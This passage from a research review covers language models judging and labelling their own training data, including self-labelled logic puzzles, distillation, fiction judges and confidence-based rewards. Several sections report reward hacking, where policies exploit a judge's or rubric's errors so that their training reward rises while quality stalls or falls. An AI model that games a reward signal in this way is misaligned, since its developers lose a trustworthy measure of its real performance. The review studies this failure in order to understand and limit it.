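Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using real facts that differ in how often people write about them. The models could both produce and check S&P 500 closing values from recent years, with little or no gap between the two, while old lottery numbers were often too obscure for them to do either. Basketball scores from around 2013 were in between. For these, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Smaller versions of both models had wider gaps, and more reasoning before answering did not close them.

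If those rates also held for answers the model wrote itself, filtering would raise its accuracy on the basketball scores from 50% to 87%. They probably wouldn't hold, because the incorrect scores came from the experimenters, not the model. A model labelling its own data has to reject its own wrong answers, which are the ones it rates most plausible. Davidson and colleagues did not train any model on self-labelled facts, so the gap they found shows only that such training might help.

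They attribute the missing gap in Natural Questions to facts that the models had already seen often enough to produce. That can't be the whole explanation, since the smallest Qwen-2 model answered only 6.5% of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues also used only multiple choice for this test, the method that had behaved most erratically on maths. But if the gap does close with exposure, a larger model should have less to gain from judging its own answers about well-known facts, which is the opposite of the trend on maths. (Davidson and colleagues treat matters of taste, such as creative writing, as a separate kind of gap.)

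### Training on self-labelled logic puzzles

The gap is measured by filtering, so it indicates only indirectly what preference training will achieve. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 models at three sizes with DPO and compared self-made labels with oracle labels at each size.

The task was Knights and Knaves, a puzzle in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Alice says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Alice were lying, Bob would be a knight and telling the truth, which would make Alice a knight too. That is a contradiction, so Alice is a knight and Bob is a knave. Two people allow 4 combinations of knights and knaves and eight people allow 256, so puzzles with more people are harder. The models were trained on puzzles with two or three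 people and tested on puzzles with two to eight.

The basic method has four steps:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each puzzle.
2. The same model judges each solution 16 times as correct or incorrect.
3. A solution counts as good if at least a share $\tau$ of the judgements call it correct, and as bad if at least a share $\tau$ call it incorrect. The method discards everything in between.
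4. Good and bad solutions to the same puzzle form pairs for DPO.

With $\tau = 0.6$, a solution needs at least 10 of the 16 votes to count as good or bad. If each judgement were right 60% of the time and the errors were independent, the method would discard about 41% of the solutions, and 90% of the remaining labels would be right. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes. With one prompt, the 4-billion-parameter model judged puzzle solutions correctly 60.0% of the time, and taking the majority of three judgements did not change that, whereas independent errors would have raised it to 64.8%. The test had only 60 questions, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that voting removes much less noise than it would if the errors were independent.

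In the revision variant, the judge also explains what is wrong with a solution, and the model rewrites it, up to four times. When the judge rejects one version and accepts the next, those two versions become the pair. Revision can produce a good solution to a puzzle even when all of the model's first attempts were wrong. The two versions may also share most of their reasoning, which makes them more likely to differ in the actual mistake.

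| Model | Before training | Own labels, best threshold | Own labels, revision | Oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The gains can be expressed in points or as a share of the gain from oracle labels:

| Model | Gain, best threshold | Gain, revision | Gain, oracle | Share captured, best threshold | Share captured, revision |
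|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 13% | 0% |
| 4B | 9.7 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 62% | 72% |
| 12B | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 59% | 87% |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained the most points, about twice as many as the 12-billion one with revision. Its odds of a correct answer also rose more, by a factor of 1.6 compared with 1.2 for the 12-billion model. But the larger model captured a larger share of the gain available from oracle labels when it could revise its solutions, while with voting alone the two models' shares were about the same.

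The 12-billion-parameter model's share is also uncertain because it is one small gain divided by another. Variation between test runs alone gives it a standard error of roughly 9 percentage points, compared with 2 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Qi and colleagues report that the larger model reached 98.5% of oracle performance, which is a ratio of final accuracies. By the same measure, the model was at 89% before any training.

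Oracle labels helped the 12-billion-parameter model little, even though it still got more than half of the test wrong. The reason isn't obvious, but the model already solved 78% of the two- and three-person puzzles, so it probably made fewer mistakes to learn from in training. The team also trained it with half the learning rate of the 4-billion-parameter model. Harder training puzzles or different settings might have given it a larger gain, and perhaps a different share.

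The single-round results in the table use the best of four threshold settings, so the threshold matters more than the table shows. At the default, $\tau = 0.6$, the smallest model fell from 7.8% to 5.6%, and it also got worse at two of the other three settings. At $\tau = 0.8$, the 12-billion-parameter model gained nothing. A strict threshold gives cleaner labels but leaves fewer pairs. Without an answer key, a developer would have no direct way to find the best setting.

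### Ability at the task matters more than size

Qi and colleagues conclude that self-labelling has a capability threshold, and suggest that a model needs about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before its labels do more good than harm. Their test of a second model family supports a threshold based on ability at the task, not size. Qwen2.5-7B started at 17.3% and reached 19.4% with either method, compared with 30.6% using oracle labels. That is only 16% of the oracle gain, a far smaller share than the smaller Gemma 3 4B captured. Across the four models, the share captured with revision rises with accuracy before training, from 0% to 16%, 72% and 87%. Four models are too few to locate a threshold precisely, but they show that parameter count is a poor guide across families.

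The team also had the two smaller Gemma models judge 50 correct and 50 incorrect puzzle solutions. The last column below is calculated from the results. If an accepted solution is paired at random with a rejected one, and exactly one of the two is correct, the column shows how often it would be the accepted one.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Such pairs labelled correctly |
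|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, before training | 32% | 30% | 52% |
| 1B, after one round | 36% | 22% | 67% |
| 4B, before training | 52% | 42% | 60% |
| 4B, after one round | 62% | 18% | 88% |

Qi and colleagues emphasise the first column. A judge that rejects two-thirds of the correct solutions leaves few good examples and puts correct solutions on the rejected side of pairs. The difference between the first two columns matters just as much, and by that measure the 1-billion-parameter model could hardly tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model wasn't much better, and with only 50 solutions of each kind, its result is compatible with guessing. Yet it gained 9.7 points from its own labels. As in Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiment, quite noisy labels were enough, presumably because many small updates in roughly the right direction add up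 while random errors partly cancel.

Training on pairs of solutions also improved the judge, although the data contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues saw a much weaker form of this effect in the original self-rewarding loop. The difference may arise because checking a puzzle uses the same reasoning as solving it, while scoring an essay has less in common with writing one.

Revision helps only when a model corrects more wrong solutions than it spoils correct ones. On 100 puzzles, one revision by the 4-billion-parameter model corrected 27 wrong solutions and spoiled 12 correct ones, raising the number of correct solutions from 59 to 74. For the 1-billion-parameter model, corrected and spoiled solutions nearly cancelled out, which helps explain why it gained nothing from revision.

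### Further rounds and the value of a few true labels

Three rounds of the basic method on the same easy puzzles raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 31.0% to 40.7%, then 43.3% and 44.1%. The gain shrank from 9.7 points in the first round to 2.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. The final score was still below the 46.6% the model reached with one round of oracle labels.

Song and colleagues saw a similar slowdown on GSM8K. They repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on the models' own accepted responses, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate at every size. But in the temporal self-rewarding study, the largest Llama model kept improving for longer than the 8-billion-parameter one. The two studies differ in task, training method and measure, so it remains unclear whether size delays the slowdown.

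Some of the apparent improvement on GSM8K came from formatting rather than judgement. After the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored higher than the responses they had trained on, because they had learned to put the final answer in the format the benchmark requires. Scores from before and after training are not enough on their own to separate the two effects.

Qi and colleagues then trained the 4-billion-parameter model in two stages, first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five. They varied whether each stage used self-made or oracle labels.

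| Labels for the easier puzzles | Labels for the harder puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 44.8% |
| Oracle | Own | 48.0% |
| Own | Oracle | 53.3% |
| Oracle | Oracle | 53.3% |

Replacing the oracle labels with the model's own labels did not lower the score in the first stage but lowered it by more than 5 points in the second. If this holds more widely, a developer with a limited supply of checked answers should use them on the hard problems and let the model label the easy ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the difficulty of the puzzles or the order of training made the difference. There is some evidence for order, because a round of oracle labels on the easy puzzles also gave a large gain when it followed a self-labelled round on the same puzzles. The score reached 53.2%, compared with 46.6% after one round of oracle labels alone, though some of the extra gain may come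 from longer training.

The paper's main claim, that self-labelling leaves a gap of 8 to 13 points, compares every version of the method with the 53.3% from two stages of oracle labels. When both sides used the same puzzles and a single round, the gap was 5.9 points with voting and 4.4 with revision.

Self-labelling made the model more consistent but did not noticeably widen the range of puzzles it could solve. Qi and colleagues measured that range with pass@32, the share of problems for which at least one of 32 attempts is correct.

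| Training | Puzzles, one attempt | Puzzles, pass@32 | Math500, one attempt | Math500, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 93.8% |
| One round | 40.7% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 94.2% |
| Two rounds | 43.3% | 78.2% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Three rounds | 44.1% | 78.8% | 78.3% | 94.0% |

Researchers call this pattern sharpening, meaning that training moves probability onto answers the model could already produce. Much more sharpening was possible, since a perfect judge choosing among 32 attempts would have found a correct answer to 78% of the puzzles. The table has no row for oracle labels, so it doesn't show whether better labels would have raised pass@32.

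Song and colleagues made such a comparison with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model. After training on responses it had accepted itself, the model was more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many attempts. That loss disappeared with correct labels but remained when the stronger 72-billion-parameter model did the judging. They attribute the loss to an imperfect judge repeatedly approving the same wrong answer to some questions, until the model seldom tries anything else.

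### From puzzles to maths, science and code

The gains were much smaller outside the puzzles. Qi and colleagues took prompts from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems that includes proofs and scientific questions with no checkable answer, and trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on 20,000 examples that the model had labelled itself. Its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on Math500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on TabMWP, a set of word problems about tables. Its accuracy on GSM8K barely changed, from 89.2% to 89.0%. Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.5 points on Math500 and less than 2 on the other benchmarks, and did slightly worse on the puzzles.

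Benchmark scores generally improved as the number of self-labelled pairs grew from 5,000 to 20,000. At 40,000 they levelled off, and scores on TabMWP and the puzzles fell. Banerjee and colleagues saw a similar early plateau with synthetic pairs from a fixed generator and judge. Qi and colleagues suspect that repetition and label noise start to dominate, and recommend more varied prompts and stricter filtering.

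They blame the small gains mainly on the difficulty of judging open-ended solutions. That may be right, but the judge's accuracy can't be the only factor. The 4-billion-parameter model judged solutions correctly 81% to 89% of the time on MATH benchmark problems, depending on the prompt, compared with 53% to 60% on the puzzles. Yet it gained only 1.6 points on Math500 and 9.7 on the puzzles. Less accurate judging can evidently produce a larger gain when the model has more to learn from the task. The model was already right on three-quarters of the maths problems, and the puzzle experiment trained and tested on the same kind of task.

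Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, obtained larger gains on similar material with much stricter filtering. Their method uses ordinary supervised training on accepted solutions, with no rejected responses, so it tests self-judging but not preference pairs. The model writes eight solutions to each question, and each solution must pass three checks:

1. The model guesses the question from the solution alone, then decides whether its guess matches the real question.
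2. It looks for factual, arithmetical and logical errors.
3. It decides whether the solution is complete and correct.

The model runs every check five times, and a single failure rules out the solution. Checking all eight solutions can take 160 calls to the model per question. The first solution to pass goes into the training data.

The table gives the average score of Qwen3 models on two benchmarks in each subject before training, with the gain in brackets.

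| Model | Maths | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.2 (+3.2) | 14.5 (+4.4) | 9.6 (+2.1) |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.3 (+8.4) | 29.7 (+5.6) | 41.3 (+4.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.2 (+4.6) | 34.9 (+2.7) | 35.5 (+5.0) |

(The paper's abstract gives the middle model's maths gain as 16.7 points, which is the sum over the two benchmarks.)

All three models improved in every subject, but the gain peaked at 4 billion parameters in maths and science. The gain grew with size only in coding, where the largest model started below the middle one and, even after training, scored slightly lower than the middle one had at the start. Lee and Liang suggest that a fixed set of questions suits some models better than others, since small models can't solve or check the hard questions and large ones have little to learn from the easy ones. The same could be true of the Gemma models and their two- and three-person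 puzzles.

The peak in maths at 4 billion parameters may be partly due to tuning. Lee and Liang compared ten ways of building the training data for that model, and the strictest filter with the most samples gave by far the best result. The other nine gave average maths gains of between 1.5 and 4.4 points, all below the 8-billion-parameter model's 4.6. The 4-billion-parameter model also trained for twice as many steps as the other two models.

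Self-judging produced only part of the gain in maths and science. When the 4-billion-parameter model trained on its own solutions without any filter, it gained about 2.4 points in maths and 3.3 in science, which is more than half of its full gain in science. In coding, unfiltered training lowered its average score by 1.6 points, whereas filtered training raised it. Asking the model only whether a solution was correct gave a smaller maths gain than the three checks did (4.9 points compared with 8.4), with the same number of samples and repetitions.

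Lee and Liang also applied the three checks at test time to solutions from the untrained models, which is nearly a direct measure of the generation-verification gap. The average maths gain was 1.8 points for the smallest model, 7.4 for the middle one and 5.2 for the largest. As a share of each model's average error rate, these gains were 2%, 14% and 11%. The relative gap rises sharply from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and then stops rising, although each of the two maths contests has only a few dozen problems, too few to distinguish 14% from 11%.

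## Creative writing judged by the model itself or by a larger model

Short stories have no oracle labels, so researchers measure progress with human readers or with a stronger language model that took no part in the training. Two experiments from 2026 used these outside judges to study the effect of model size. In one, models of up to 14 billion parameters judged their own stories, and the larger ones improved more over their starting points. The other varied the sizes of the judge and the policy separately, and a judge larger than the policy gave better results than one of equal size. In some runs of both experiments, the training judge's ratings kept rising while the stories did not improve or got worse.

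### How overoptimisation unfolds

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the standard measurements of this effect. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead and treated its score as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

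The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting policy. The curves fit two simple formulas, one for picking the best of $n$ samples and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the DPO loss. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises and $\beta$ sets how soon the proxy's errors offset the gains. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

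Under reinforcement learning, a larger reward model lowered $\beta$ and left $\alpha$ almost unchanged. If $\alpha = 1$ and a small reward model has $\beta = 0.5$, quality peaks at $d = 2.7$ with a gain of 1.36. If a larger reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.4, the policy can go as far as $d = 4.5$ before quality starts to fall, and the peak gain rises to 1.79.

Random noise in the proxy slows the improvement but can't reverse it if the noise is normally distributed. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

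Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but the two peaked at nearly the same distance from their starting points. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given distance; it had the same effect as stopping early. DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits their win rates.

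Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ draws lies at most about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. A policy that stays within a KL divergence of $K$ can't gain more than $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The lower of the two limits applies, so the best possible gain grows like

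$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit only from about 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2. In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs for judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gain followed this pattern closely over that range, even with random errors in a third of the labels, though a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. The experiment only selected among samples from a fixed policy, so the rule is untested for policy training. But it gives one reason more pairs from the same source add so little, and it implies that a policy should move away from its starting point only as far as its judge's data can support.

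### A frozen copy as the judge

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained models to write short fiction with no judge other than a frozen copy of the model itself. The only new human input was a rubric, a written list of 13 criteria such as coherent plot, believable characters and originality. Training went as follows:

1. The model writes eight stories for the same prompt.
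2. The frozen copy compares every pair of stories on one criterion.
3. Each story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats.
4. The model trains by reinforcement learning, which makes stories with above-average rewards more likely.
5. Every 100 steps, a new criterion joins the list. The newest one gets half the weight and the older ones share the other half equally.

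With five criteria active, for example, the newest counts for 50% of the reward and the others for 12.5% each. Once all 13 are active, the judge must make 364 comparisons per prompt, which takes a lot of compute.

GPT-5.2 then compared each trained model's stories with stories from the same model before this training, using a set of prompts called FictionBench. Within the Qwen3 family, the trained models' win rate rose with size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. Motwani and colleagues conclude that the method should work even better for the largest models.

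The data don't fully support that conclusion. The 4-billion-parameter model had already reached 73.9% in the main experiment, so nearly all of the increase came below that size. An evaluation run uses 40 pairs of stories, so a win rate near 75% from a single run has a standard error of about 7 points. GPT-5.2 judged each pair seven times, but this doesn't make up for the small number of stories. The team also tuned the learning rate separately for the larger models and trained the 14-billion-parameter model on 12 stories per prompt instead of eight.

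Gains also depend on more than model size. Llama-3.2-3B reached a win rate of 76.4%, slightly higher than that of a Qwen3 model almost five times as large. The difference is well within the noise, so a small model from another family can gain about as much. Llama may have started out weaker, which would make its starting point easier to beat, but we can't tell from the win rates alone.

Comparisons with larger untrained models help put the gain in perspective.

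| Untrained opponent | Win rate of the 4B model before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.8% | 27.9% |

The trained model still lost more often than it won against an untrained model twice its size, but the improvement is large, and larger than its 73.9% win rate over its own starting point would suggest. If a single quality scale explained all the results, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, that gain would have raised the win rates to only about 28% and 5%. Perhaps training removed a few faults that had made the small model lose almost every comparison with the larger ones, or perhaps it moved the stories towards GPT-5.2's particular preferences.

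Human readers provide the best check on the second possibility. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which, and they preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. On a separate writing benchmark, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model 69.3% of the time, DeepSeek V3.2 65.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus 59.2%, but Claude's scores on that benchmark's own rubric fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.0. So the stories improved, but the size of the improvement depends on who judges them. The team ran the human test at only one model size, so the evidence for the trend with size comes from GPT-5.2's judgments.

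### Why a fixed rubric stops working

The main baseline scored each story against the whole rubric at once. Its training reward climbed almost to the maximum, but its win rate levelled off early, at 55% to 65%. Its stories became more repetitive than the untrained model's, and some contained stray non-English text. With the gradual rubric, repetition fell below its starting level and the win rate was still improving after 1,000 steps.

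Motwani and colleagues also trained models on a single criterion for 200 steps. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked near step 100 and then declined. Gao and colleagues described the same curve, though here the model itself was the judge. A story can keep scoring higher on a criterion such as building tension after the extra tension has started to spoil it. Because of this result, the team added a criterion every 100 steps.

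They explain the method's success by splitting the generation-verification gap, for a judge that picks the better of two samples, into a product:

$$\mathrm{gap} = \mu\,\nu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average difference in quality between two stories for the same prompt, and $\nu$ measures how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%, giving more weight to large differences in quality. If two stories differ by 0.2 on average and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gap is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. For a small enough training step, average quality rises in proportion to this product. Progress stops if the stories become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart. Quality falls if the judge starts to prefer worse stories, which is the only one of these changes that could produce a decline like the one after step 100.

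The experiments support the use of comparisons more clearly than the gradual rubric. These are the FictionBench win rates of the 4-billion-parameter model under four versions of the reward:

| How the judge rates stories | Whole rubric at once | One criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| A score for each story | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparison of pairs | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Comparing pairs instead of scoring raised the win rate by 12 to 18 points. Introducing the criteria gradually raised it by 4 points with comparisons but lowered it by 2 with scores. Three random orderings of the criteria gave win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, so a difference of 4 points could easily be due to chance. Introducing the criteria gradually also kept the model's word choices more varied, which may matter more in longer runs.

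The pattern reversed on HealthBench, a test of health advice. Scoring answers against the whole rubric improved the result by 8.3%. Introducing criteria gradually raised the improvement to 13.4%, and adding comparisons raised it only to 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists side effects, are easy enough to check that a plain score works well.

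Any rubric can also leave out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy exploited judging errors less when the judge was stronger, but it didn't stop. Even strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model. The human readers in the fiction experiment gave an overall preference, so omissions from a rubric don't affect their judgments.

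### Judges larger than the policy

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied judge size and policy size independently. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, marking the more upvoted story in each pair as better. This reference model agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label about 21,800 more pairs and trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on them. Each judge supplied the labels for online DPO with policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the reference model rated the resulting stories.

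There were two kinds of judges. Answer-only judges name the better story immediately and were trained to imitate the reference model's labels. Reasoning judges write out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. The table gives Elo ratings averaged over the five best points in each run.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only judge | Reasoning judge |
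|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | 1326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1402 |

With answer-only judges, the 4-billion-parameter policy kept improving as the judge became larger than the policy. Training with the 14-billion-parameter judge gave it a lead of 163 points over the same policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge, or about a 72% win rate. Every run started from the same policy, so the whole difference comes from the judge. Among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did best.

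The last row doesn't show that the larger policy improved more. The 8-billion-parameter policy ended 178 points above the 4-billion one with the same answer-only judge, but it also started as a better writer, and these ratings measure only final quality. The same caution applies to the team's summary of all 16 runs, in which doubling the size of the policy added 176 points and doubling the size of an answer-only judge added 136.

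Larger policies also peaked sooner under reasoning judges. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best when the run ended at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion one around step 130. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its own judge rose by 163 points, while its rating from the reference model fell by 301. The two ratings use different scales, so the sizes of these changes can't be compared directly, but their opposite directions are consistent with overoptimisation.

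Gao and colleagues had found that policies of different sizes peak at about the same distance. The two results may be compatible, because Raychev and colleagues counted training steps and had no reliable measure of distance, and a larger policy might move farther per step. But in the earlier study the larger policy moved slightly less per step, so it's also possible that stronger policies find a reasoning judge's weaknesses sooner.

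Keeping the policy close to its starting point did not help in either of the 2026 experiments. Raychev and colleagues got their best ratings with the weakest constraint they tried, a DPO $\beta$ of 0.002. When Motwani and colleagues added a KL penalty, the win rate fell to 50.5%, erasing almost all of the improvement. Both results fit the earlier finding that such a penalty works much like stopping training early, which would hurt here because the policies could still improve.

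### When a more accurate judge is a worse teacher

Reasoning judges had higher static accuracy than answer-only judges at every size. Yet answer-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, and in five of those the difference was larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. Even among checkpoints of a single 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

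One likely reason is that the accuracy test used stories written by people, while the judges rated stories written by the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show how much this difference can matter in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They trained reward models on different mixtures of a policy's own responses and responses from a standard dataset, all labelled by the same gold reward model.

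| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on dataset responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Only dataset responses | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| Half of each | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| Only the policy's responses | 63.0% | 66.0% |

A developer who chose the reward model with the highest accuracy on the dataset would get the one that was worst at judging the policy's responses. In these experiments, reward models that did well on the dataset but badly on the policy's responses tended to work poorly for training.

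Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores every plausible response between 0.70 and 0.71 might rank them all perfectly, but it provides only a weak training signal. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the rewards across the policy's responses. Reducing the variance eightfold therefore doubles this minimum time. When they compressed the scores of a perfectly accurate reward model without changing its rankings, the policy improved more slowly than it did with much less accurate reward models. Some imperfect reward models worked better than the gold reward for the first couple of passes through the data, but they lost this advantage as the policy began to exploit their errors.

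This may help explain why comparisons worked so much better than scores for fiction. Scores that bunch near the top of the scale, as in self-rewarding loops, have little variance. But if a judge ranks eight stories consistently, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of one-seventh, however similar the stories are. When the stories are equally good, though, these differences in reward are only noise.

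Low variance can't explain the results of Raychev and colleagues, because online DPO uses only which story won. The kind of mistake the judge makes probably matters there, because a policy, like a reward model, can learn consistent errors but not random ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) develops a theory of which errors do harm and finds that some are harmless or even helpful. Accuracy measures that account for this usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

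Accuracy still matters. Malik and colleagues call it a prerequisite for good training, though not a guarantee. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own policy instead of using the finished model. Accuracy matters most when a judge only has to pick the best of several samples. A perfectly accurate judge is always the best choice for that, even if its scores are close together.

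Raychev and colleagues' evidence has serious limits. All of it depends on one reference model, which is an answer-only judge and may share preferences with the answer-only judges it labelled data for. As a check, the team had a much larger Qwen3 model compare stories from the two kinds of training. It preferred those trained with answer-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. The reference model also rated very monotonous writing highly. When a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge trained a policy of the same size, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak had the same opening line.

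A larger judge can imitate the reference model more closely, including its quirks, so some of the 163-point gain from larger judges may likewise reflect a closer match to the reference model's preferences rather than better stories. The 80 comparisons didn't test this, because each one compared policies whose judges were the same size.

### What happens when the judge grows with the policy

Gao and colleagues and Hou and colleagues both found that larger policies gain less from a judge of fixed size. A larger judge increases a given policy's gain, at least as scored by the reference model. When models judge themselves, the policy and the judge grow together, so both effects apply. The fiction results suggest that the benefit of a better judge outweighs the policy's shrinking room for improvement up to about 4 billion parameters. Between 4 and 14 billion, models' win rates over their own starting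 points hardly change. This pattern fits the opposing effects that Song and colleagues measured on maths, but it depends on a few noisy win rates.

A model that judges itself can never have a judge larger than the policy, and the 14-billion-parameter judge's results suggest that this hurts performance. The lack of outside labels also hurts it. In a separate test, Raychev and colleagues used an untrained Qwen3-4B to judge a policy that started as the same model, which amounts to self-judging with a frozen copy. As an answer-only judge, it brought the policy to a peak rating of 476, compared with 961 when the judge had first trained on the reference model's labels. With reasoning judges, the peaks were 542 without that training and 803 with it. The reference model favours judges that learned from it, so these differences overstate the benefit of the training. With reasoning judges, the untrained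 judge's policy was also ahead by step 460, at 542 to 501.

If policies tend to overoptimise sooner once they are larger than their judge, scaling the judge in proportion to the policy should delay the peak. The obvious test would be to pair the 8-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter judge, but Raychev and colleagues didn't run it.

A larger starting model gives a better judge, but the judge stays fixed as the policy trains. Gao and colleagues estimated that retraining the proxy $k$ times at equal intervals over a distance $d$ would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gain. In the example with $\beta = 0.4$ and $d = 4.5$, three rounds would add about 2.0 to a gain of 1.8. This optimistically assumes that each new proxy is as good as the first was at the start. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a gold reward model and found that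 overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but improvements began to level off after three rounds.

Those updates used new labels from the gold model, which a self-judging model doesn't have. Newer methods adapt the judge during training. *EvoRS* (2026) uses a reward system that changes along with the policy, and it received the highest writing scores of the methods compared from each of three outside judges. *J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge alongside its policy without any starting data. The judge's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, mostly on the hard pairs that an improving policy is likely to produce. That is encouraging, but a small rise in static accuracy doesn't guarantee a better policy, since the 79.2% judge trained a better one than the 82.3% judge did.

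## Confidence and majority vote as the only reward

Some training methods reward a model for the answers it gives most often or with the most confidence, without a prompted judge to evaluate their content. On maths problems, these methods usually raise accuracy at first. When there are many training problems, accuracy later falls, and in the worst runs the model ends up giving the same answer to every question. These rewards can only favour answers the model already prefers, so the outcome depends on how often those answers are right and on how training on one problem affects the others.

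### Rewards without a judge

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these rewards. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally relies on an answer key. In the formulas below, the response has $L$ tokens (words or parts of words), and $\pi_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$.

| Reward | Formula |
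|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the response gives the most common answer among $N$ samples, otherwise 0 |
| Probability | $\prod_{t=1}^{L} \pi_t(y_t)$ |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \pi_t(y_t)$ |
| Negative entropy | $-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} H(\pi_t)$ |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}(U \parallel \pi_t)$ |

The entropy $H$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, and $U$ is the distribution that gives every token the same probability. The last four rewards all measure confidence. Majority voting measures agreement between samples. When used to form preference pairs, it ranks any response with the most common answer above any response without it.

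*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) uses the term "sharpening" for any process that moves a model towards responses with a higher self-reward. Sharpening improves the model only if those responses are also better. Training can be useful even though the model can already compute the reward, because finding the highest-reward response among all possible ones takes a lot of computation.

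### Two prompts under majority voting

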